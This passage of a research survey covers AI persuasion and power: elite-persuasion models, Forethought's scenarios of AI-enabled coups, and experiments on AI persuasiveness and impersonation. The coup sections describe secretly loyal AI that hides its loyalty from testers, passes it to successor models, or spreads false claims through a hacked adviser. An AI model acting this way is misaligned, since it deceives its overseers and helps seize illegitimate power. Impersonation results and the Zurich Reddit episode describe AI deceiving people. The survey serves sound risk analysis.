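Suppose A governs today and B governs in the last period. If A leaves support within Δ of one half, B will get its way and A will get nothing. But if A raises support for policy 1 to 1/2 + Δ, B won't find it worthwhile to overturn the majority. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". It protects A only partly, because A may want policy 0 tomorrow while B is happy with policy 1.

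With *k* = 25, the semi-lock is at 70%. Suppose that 60% of the public supports policy 1, A wants it today, and A has a 50% chance of wanting it tomorrow. Raising support to 70% costs A 0.25 and brings an expected gain of 0.5, so A does it. A single elite in the same position would lower support to about 57%.

Cheaper persuasion can undo this. At *k* = 6.25, the semi-lock is at 90%, and reaching it from 60% costs A 0.56, more than the 0.5 A would gain. So A leaves opinion at 60%, and B can overturn the majority. If *k* is below 4, no semi-lock exists, because even a unanimous public would be worth turning.

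Kunievsky finds a similar pattern in simulations over 600 periods. When persuasion is expensive, the two elites often don't try to shift the opinion of a cohesive public. When it is cheap, opinion returns to an even split because neither elite can deter the other.

In this version, cheap persuasion gives the governing elite a lot of power, but it doesn't let either elite dominate, because the two take turns in office by assumption. An elite can't use its persuasive power to win another term, ban its rival or pack the courts. The opposition can't campaign, and citizens never notice what is happening to them or organise against it. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but they exclude most of the ways real governments become permanent and most of the ways people stop them.

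Both elites also face the same costs in this model, but the calculation can be redone with unequal costs. If persuasion is cheap for A (*k* = 6.25) and still expensive for B (*k* = 25), A needs only 70% support to deter B, and getting there from 60% costs A just 0.06. When both had cheap persuasion, A couldn't afford to deter B at all. An elite gains the most lasting advantage when it has cheap persuasion and its rival doesn't.

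### Users, suppliers and small groups

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also worry about unequal access. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They describe two ways this could strengthen people who are already powerful, and argue that it could also help the weak.

Power could go to those with the best access to AI, probably large companies, political campaigns and states. Since AI was more persuasive than the experts as well as ordinary people, these organisations could use it to replace the professionals who now write to voters and customers for them, and to do far more of this work.

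Suppliers could also gain power, even if every user has equal access. If two campaigns use the same model and each moves opinion three points in its own direction, the effects cancel out. But if the supplier trains the model to argue one side less well, so that it moves opinion by only two points, the other side gains a point, which is enough to win a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers can do this by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Participants in their experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so suppliers also have a lot of influence over how truthful the persuasion is.

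A campaign that suspects its model is slanted can ask a competing supplier's model to argue the same case and compare the results. Suppliers' power therefore depends on how many good models there are and how easily customers can switch. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, argue that large technology companies want to build language models into the whole web because this would place the companies between users and everything users read. A company in that position could influence voters directly, so it wouldn't need to win over campaigns.

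Cheaper persuasion isn't enough by itself to help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, contrary to the levelling argument. Suppose a conversation with a paid canvasser costs $20 and one with an AI costs five cents. A charity with $1,000 can now buy 20,000 conversations instead of 50, but a company with $1 million can buy 20 million instead of 50,000, which is still a thousand times as many as the charity.

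The charity gains on the company only because the audience is limited. In a city with a million adults, the company can talk to everyone and the charity to 20,000 people, so the company's advantage in people reached falls from 1,000 to one to 50 to one. But the company can talk to each adult twenty times, which would matter if persuasion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared after five to ten months. In the model in *Polarization by Design*, opinion stays wherever the last elite put it. If opinion drifts back, someone has to keep paying to hold it in place, which favours whoever has the larger budget.

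AI persuasion might also leave citizens better informed, because it seems to work by giving people a lot of information. This depends on how accurate that information is compared with the advertising and campaigning it would replace, and on whether people can absorb so many claims.

All these effects could be smaller outside the experiments. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part. In ordinary life, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, and messaging services may block accounts whose owners can't prove who they are. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. If so, the owners of large platforms and mailing lists have an advantage that others won't get from a better model.

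### When leaders no longer need to persuade

Kunievsky's elites have to win people over because they need a majority to carry out a policy. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free leaders from depending on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, expose plans or go on strike. If AI systems did these people's jobs, a small group or even one person might be able to seize a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They are writing about AI that can control robots and surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

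Such systems might be openly loyal to one leader. During a military crisis, for example, a president might insist that robot soldiers obey the commander-in-chief, as human soldiers are supposed to. Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, but the robots would refuse only if somebody had designed them to. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Davidson suggests that 10% of the military AI might be enough for a plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

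Other systems might appear to serve the army or the government while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment.

A few people might also have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies may be able to compete, and they may keep their most dangerous models from the public. Inside such a company, AI could replace the researchers who now need access, so that only a few executives or officials still have it. They could use the AI to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a campaign against the courts and legislature.

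### How much of a coup is persuasion?

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. The plotter can command openly loyal robots, activate secretly loyal ones, hack the army's systems, or secretly build a private army. None of these requires persuading the public. Secret loyalties do require deceiving the engineers and inspectors who test the systems, but personal charm won't help the plotter do that.

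Persuasion matters more in an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his power. In Forethought's example, a head of state uses exclusive access to AI to win landslide elections with targeted messages. He also spies on the population, prosecutes his opponents and stages a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign country, which gives him an excuse for emergency powers. He might never win a large enough majority without the messages, but they wouldn't be enough to put his opponents in prison.

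Deception can also decide a conventional military coup. In episode 46 of AXRP, Davidson summarises the theory in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most side with whoever they expect to win. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to believe it and act on it, which makes it true. A minority can therefore win even if most of the army dislikes it.

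AI could take the place of the radio station. In another Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it. They use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The lie is simple and has to last only a few hours. It works because the officers trust the same adviser, so a second, independent one would be a serious obstacle.

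Davidson thinks that openly loyal AI throughout the army and government could be enough for a coup, even without brilliant strategic advice. He finds it "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal AI. The obvious use of that access would be to ask how to get loyal systems into the army. Like Barnes, he expects AI to become good at persuasion before strategy, which would mean that persuasive AI arrives before AI that makes a coup possible.

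Alex Kastner gives persuasion a larger role in AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), a scenario about a power-hungry chief executive whose company builds superintelligent AI. The AI nudges people all over the internet with messages tailored to what it has learned about each person's emotional triggers. Kastner presents this as one plausible story among several. A commenter on the scenario thinks a company is so unlikely to take over the world that success would remain unlikely even if the AI's secret loyalty made it ten times as probable. The commenter isn't confident, because this depends on how far manipulating social media algorithms can shift political power, which nobody really knows.

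### Objections to the coup argument

In episode 46 of *AXRP*, Filan raises the objection that other people would have powerful AI too and could use it to stop the plotter. Davidson answers that having access to AI is different from controlling an institution. The president's opponents could ask their own AI for advice, but they couldn't install it in robots that the government owns. This is a good answer for an army of robots, but a weaker one for an army or civil service that is still mostly people, who could use whatever AI they liked and could still refuse.

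A company would find a coup harder than a president would. A president can openly demand loyal AI and claim the law allows it, but a company has to hide the loyalty from its own employees and from outside testers. Even then, someone might discover it years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. The company's main model also wouldn't control the whole army, so the company would have to plant hidden controls in hundreds of different military systems while contractors and security staff checked the designs. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

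Filan also suggests that plotters should fear their own AI, because if a company can make an AI that hides its loyalty to the chief executive, the AI might also be hiding goals of its own. Davidson replies that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, and that the AI might know how to pass only the tests it had trained on. He accepts that a chief executive who worried about this would hesitate to rush the AI into the army, but this protects only against cautious plotters.

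Some critics agree that AI-enabled coups are a danger but question whether preventing them should be a priority. In the forum thread *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that preventing coups could do more harm than good if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one. Someone replies that a coup would probably make an AI takeover easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't ask people to supervise it, since most people would oppose the coup. Another commenter worries that leaders will use the fear of coups as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies.

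The evidence for the whole account is also indirect. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in established democracies, and nobody has yet carried one out with robots. The scenarios show how the parts could fit together, but not how likely that is.

### Companies, crime and politics

Cheap persuasion may help most companies less than it appears to, because their competitors can buy it too. Chaudhary and Penn describe a prototype by John Nay that searches for bills in the US Congress that affect a given company, then writes to their sponsors to ask for changes. A small firm could use such a tool as easily as a large one. But if thousands of firms did, sponsors would probably stop reading the letters and listen to the lobbyists they already knew. The suppliers of the models would earn money from all of these firms, and in Forethought's account they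 are the only companies that might take over a country.

Criminals benefit most from cheap persuasion because they don't need a human caller for each victim. The effects of AI persuasion fade, which makes it expensive for a political campaign but hardly affects a fraudster. A fraudster doesn't need a majority, and a victim has to believe the story only until the money is sent. However, one gang's success doesn't prevent other gangs from using the same tools, so none of these accounts gives a reason to expect criminals to become dominant.

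Restricting access to the most capable models would hinder criminals, but it would also create the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Opening them to everyone would prevent that exclusivity but help criminals. As a compromise, Davidson and his co-authors suggest that models too dangerous to release be shared with auditors and several branches of government.

The accounts imply different political warning signs. If Kunievsky is right about a single elite, large majorities will shrink, even those that agree with the government. If access matters most, results will follow spending, and if suppliers matter most, results will follow the positions that popular models argue for. If Davidson and his co-authors are right, opinion polls may reveal very little, and the warning signs will be in military contracts and in the rules about whose orders AI systems obey.

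## Experiments on how well AI persuades

Many of the arguments above assume that AI can persuade better than people can, and researchers have now tested this directly. The toughest test so far is the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

### AI against expert persuaders

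In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many points higher participants' final agreement was than the control group's.

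The researchers tried hard to find humans who could beat the AI. They held a knockout tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the top tenth. They hired debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let them choose the policies. They also hired canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

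| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |

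Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, which depended on how their results compared with AI's.

AI's own effect was about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

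The researchers found little sign that these averages hid individual humans who were more persuasive than AI. The highest estimate for an individual in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. The researchers had adjusted extreme scores towards the group's average because nobody had enough conversations for a precise score. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 individual estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

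Forty-three of the debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance, but was still 4.1 points smaller than AI's.

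### Why AI did better

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AIs to replies as short as the debaters' and made them wait as long before sending them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The researchers think AI's advantage came from the number of checkable claims it made. AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

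This doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, because the slower AI also wrote less and kept people waiting, and the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random. They also suggest that a long, instant reply may leave people less time to think of objections.

Earlier experiments that varied the AI's instructions provide more direct evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and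 deep canvassing, a campaigning method built on personal conversation.

But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave chatbots the same instruction to use facts and found that it didn't make them more persuasive overall. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges or against raising the US minimum wage. Chatbots given the instruction raised support for these positions by 19.6 percentage points on immigration and 13.9 on the minimum wage, compared with 21.0 and 13.3 for chatbots simply told to persuade. The instruction seemed to make Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

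Newer models may already offer plenty of facts without being asked, which would explain why the instruction no longer helps much, but not why GPT-4.1 got worse. Facts still seem to matter. In an experiment with Canadian voters, the AI's persuasive effect fell by more than half when researchers prevented it from citing facts and data, according to Science in Poland.

If AI's advantage comes from the speed and volume of its writing, it may not apply to speech, because an AI on the telephone or an AI avatar in a meeting can't deliver 294 words in a second. These experiments all used text, so none of them tested this.

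### True and false claims

In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 claims the models made to people. They compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and makes some up.

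The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it just to use information. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their experiments, a model that made more false claims was also no more persuasive than one that made the same total number of claims with fewer false ones.

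In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

A persuader with plenty of true facts therefore has little reason to lie, at least in a short conversation with a stranger. Someone with a weak case has more to gain from lying, because AI can supply as many claims as they need and the audience probably won't notice which are false. An opponent who checked the claims might make lying less effective, but these conversations included no such opponent.

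### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Bigger models are more persuasive, but not by much. In the 2025 UK experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an increase of about 1.6 points in its persuasive effect. If the gain were much larger, power would go to whoever could afford the biggest models.

Post-training, which turns a model trained on huge amounts of text into a usable assistant, made a bigger difference. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8, although the two were probably the same size. That gap is about as large as the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. People who use a model through a chat window can't see how the supplier post-trained it, so an update could make it much more persuasive without their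 knowing.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second AI on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

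The improvement to the small model supports the view that persuasive AI will spread widely, because a supplier can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But achieving it took more than one person with a laptop. The second AI was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI controls, and the training data came from tens of thousands of paid conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, doesn't allow them to share most transcripts from the later experiments, partly because others could use such data to train persuasive models.

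Personalisation added surprisingly little, 0.4 points on average and no more than one point with any method. The researchers gave some models the listener's opinion on the issue and reasons for holding it, and in some cases age, gender, party and other details. Kastner's story of a chief executive whose AI nudges each person through their emotional triggers would need personalisation to work much better than this. But an assistant with years of someone's private messages would have far more information to use, and these experiments don't show how much that would help.

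The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were false.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Policy proposals that people have barely thought about are easier to argue for than a presidential candidate. Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the main candidates in three elections, and told participants that they were talking to an AI. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises the results.

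In an experiment with more than 2,300 people in the US two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Even the smaller shift is considerable for such well-known candidates, and the larger was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles shortly before their 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

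About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the US said they had changed how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Voters who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. These results suggest that AI persuasion would matter most in local votes and referendums, where many people don't have a firm opinion yet.

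The US experiment's comparison with advertisements relies on older studies with different participants. Two studies by a team at Yale University compare chatbots with advertisements more directly and suggest that newer models are more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on 10,417 people and found them about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, newer models were more persuasive than the videos. On immigration, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model and Grok 4 the least.

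The lead was larger on the minimum wage, 13.6 points against 5.9, but the evidence is weaker. A technical fault stopped the video from playing, so the researchers estimated its effect from their earlier study. The videos also lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so some of AI's advantage may come from taking up more of people's time. A campaign would still benefit from that if voters were willing to spend the time.

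The evidence is mixed on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In the 2025 UK experiments, chatting with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They tested controversial issues in the US, where people may be less open to argument in any form.

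### Persuading people to give money

People who say they have changed their minds don't always act differently, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something non-political. The canvassers came from a firm that had already raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

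AI raised the average share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts, as it persuaded only 6 percentage points more people to give something than the canvassers did.

This is better evidence than an opinion rating, because the participants gave up real money. But the sums were tiny, the researchers had given them the money a few minutes earlier, and charities are easy to like. Getting someone to hand over their savings is much harder, although a fraudster can also lie about who is asking.

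### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Most had held their conversations about ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much these participants gave.

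The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and some participants didn't respond, but the results fit those of shorter studies. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, 57% remained after five weeks, both for the chatbot and for a three-minute video of a teacher. The studies used different models and topics, so these numbers don't show a single rate of decline, but in all of them the effect weakened over time and did not disappear right away.

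Ten months later, 1.9 points of the change remained. At least part of the original change was probably genuine, since participants who were only trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to do so after that long.

A campaign could offset the decay by holding its conversations just before an election or by repeating them. But nobody knows whether a tenth conversation adds to the effect of the first nine or only annoys people. The answer matters a lot for assistants that people consult every day.

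### Telling people that a message comes from AI

A simple defence would be to label AI messages, in the hope that people will discount them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

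The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved about one point less than those who saw the human label, with a margin of error of nearly two points. The difference between people who saw the AI label and those who saw no label was 0.1 points. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

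Chen and colleagues found the same in conversation. Their chatbot told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive either way, both immediately and five weeks later.

Other researchers have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. But Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive people judge an argument to be rarely matches whether it changes their minds, so people may think less of an AI's argument and still be persuaded by it.

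These results apply to sensible, factual arguments about policies on which most people don't have strong views. The persuasiveness of an argument about college athletes' pay doesn't depend on who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues point out that an AI label might do more to weaken messages that rely on personal experience. A scammer who impersonates someone's daughter to ask for money needs the victim to believe that the daughter is asking, so an AI label that the victim believed would ruin the fraud.

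### What paid chats between strangers cannot show

The researchers paid participants to hold these conversations. Rand points out that outside an experiment, a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it.

The experiments also had nobody arguing for the other side. In a real campaign, voters hear from both parties, their friends and the news, often on the same day. An experiment with only one persuader measures what AI can do without opposition. Those conditions are closer to a country where the government controls the media than to a contested election.

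The persuaders were also strangers. AI might not beat a doctor, a colleague or an old friend, because people already trust them in a way they wouldn't trust a tournament winner in a 14-minute chat. But testing only strangers could also lead researchers to underestimate AI. The politician's assistant in the previous arguments is persuasive because it has been right for months before it lies, and none of these experiments gave an AI time to earn that kind of trust.

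The rules may also have held the humans back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent secret use of AI, which also stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared paragraphs. They couldn't type while waiting for a reply either. The experts included champions and professionals, but no politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople.

Above all, changing an opinion by 13 points on average is very different from getting a particular person to do something dangerous, such as joining a coup. The experiments show that AI can be better than experts at influencing many people slightly, which matters for campaigns, advertising and fundraising. They provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade the few people whose decisions matter most in the takeover scenarios.

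### How reach can matter more than skill

If 2% of 100,000 voters talk to an AI, and 1.9% of those 2,000 people switch sides as a result, 38 votes change.

This calculation assumes that attitude points can be counted as votes. An average rise of 1.9 points could mean that a few people changed their minds completely, or that everyone became slightly more favourable and nobody changed their vote. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, which would give between 8 and 66 votes.

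With the same assumption, the number of votes changed is the number of voters, times the share who have a conversation, times the effect:

| Effect of a conversation | 2% reached | 10% reached | 50% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 points (AI, months later) | 38 | 190 | 950 |
| 7.3 points (human persuaders, immediately) | 146 | 730 | 3,650 |
| 12.9 points (AI, immediately) | 258 | 1,290 | 6,450 |

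Replacing human persuaders with AI at the same reach increases the number of voters persuaded by about three-quarters. Reaching 4% of voters instead of 2% doubles that number, even if the persuasion is no more effective. A campaign whose human persuaders reach 10% of voters would persuade almost three times as many as a campaign whose AI reaches 2%.

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so audience size usually determines which have the most influence. AI could still matter by making conversations cheap enough to offer to everyone, but getting people to take part is harder than making the offer.

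Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, a rival with about twice the money could match the chatbot campaign using ordinary advertisements. Chatbots were then only as persuasive as campaign videos. If newer ones are 50% more effective, as the 2026 result on immigration suggests, and attention costs the same, the price would fall to between $32 and $49. However, the researchers also found that traditional campaigns were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising time but can't make more voters talk to a chatbot.

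## Experiments on how well AI impersonates people

A campaign may struggle to find voters who will talk to a chatbot, but an impostor gets attention more easily because most people answer a message that seems to come from their boss or their daughter. Whether they notice the deception depends a lot on who the AI claims to be. It is easier for an AI to pass as a human than to convince someone's friends that it is that person.

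### Passing as a stranger

The classic experiment is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. If the judge can't tell them apart, he or she should mistake the machine for the human about half the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 of these games, played by 284 students and paid online participants. Each game lasted up to five minutes, with about eight messages per conversation. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games, and Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, in 56%. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, so most judges weren't just guessing.

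The models needed some direction to impersonate people well. The researchers had told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When told little more than to convince the judge, GPT-4.5 won 36% of games and Llama 38%. This need for direction would barely hinder an impostor, since writing a paragraph of instructions takes very little effort.

Judges can only compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write. A model that plays a slangy 19-year-old may fit their idea of a person better than a real person who writes formally, which could explain how a machine can pass for human more often than humans do. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants might have done just as well if someone had told them to play the same part.

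People also mistake real humans for machines when they have no machine to compare them with. In an earlier experiment, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each participant talk to one partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short tests like these show only that AI can pass a very simple version of the Turing test, one in which humans also do poorly. Jones and Bergen partly answered this objection in 2026 by running another 396 games that lasted 15 minutes each. Judges still picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of its games and Llama in 56%. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than the rest. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or ordered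 their partner to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), ChatGPT 5.2 passed as human in Finnish. Of 36 Finnish judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the AI and three couldn't decide. The researchers had expected the model to fail because Finnish has fewer speakers than English, so models are trained on less Finnish text, and because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. The model wrote the instructions for its own role at the researchers' request. They also told it how long the human's answer was, which may have helped.

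The judges' main mistake was to take colloquial Finnish as a sign that a human was writing. They did this in 23 exchanges, and were right twice and wrong 15 times. If other small languages are similar, their speakers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to identify an impostor from abroad.

All these judges knew that a machine was taking part, but outside an experiment, most people don't ask themselves whether they are talking to one. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

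Researchers at the University of Zurich took advantage of this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that the researchers had spent months posting AI-written comments there from accounts with invented identities. One account posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators had learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

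The researchers argued that they couldn't test persuasion realistically if users knew about the experiment, but the moderators, Reddit and many other researchers condemned it. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, its rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and some users had been discussing painful subjects with AI personas. The researchers had also used AI to guess users' personal details from their old posts. They later decided not to publish their results. The episode suggests that AI personas can go unnoticed for months among people who like to argue, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody asked the users who they thought they were talking to.

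### Passing as someone the judge knows

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 real people and tested them on 114 participants who knew the person being imitated, some as family. Participants chatted for three minutes with either the imitation or the real person, then guessed which it was. They judged the best imitation to be the real person in 44% of conversations, and correctly recognized the real person in 71%.

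The best imitation came from a small, freely available model that the researchers had trained on the person's messages for less than $5 of computing. It could also look up memories drawn from those messages. Larger models that had the memories but only a sample conversation to copy did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 25% of the time and GPT-4o 5%. They failed mostly because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic.

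Participants found the best imitation more human when they discussed something personal, such as a favourite holiday, than when they discussed whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so personal questions may not be a good way to catch an impostor. The imitation's memories came from as much as 11 years of messages. A fraudster who had only somebody's public posts would probably do worse, but one who had broken into the person's account might have everything he needed.

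*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with human impostors. The AI imitated the lead author using an archive of about 434,000 messages between him and other people, and the judges were friends who had known him for two to 13 years. In ten games, a judge chose between the AI and another friend pretending to be him, and the AI won seven. In 20 more games, the judge chose between the AI and the real lead author, and the AI again won seven. With so few games, either result could be due to chance.

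These judges did not know that an AI might be involved, and only six of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected one. Some had noticed that their friend used too many emojis or opened three messages the same way. Another became suspicious when the friend didn't argue back after being called incompetent. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by 2026, and a newer one might be less repetitive.

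Text seems to be a poor way of recognising people even without AI. In 30 all-human games among groups of friends, judges identified the right friend only 17 times. Those who got it wrong were still 72% confident on average.

However, the rules stopped judges from asking about shared experiences, which is the best defence and one that anyone suspicious can use in real life. Judges had to keep to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and couldn't ask what they had given their friend for his birthday. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI had seen the same exchange but didn't pick up on the clue.

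### Voices

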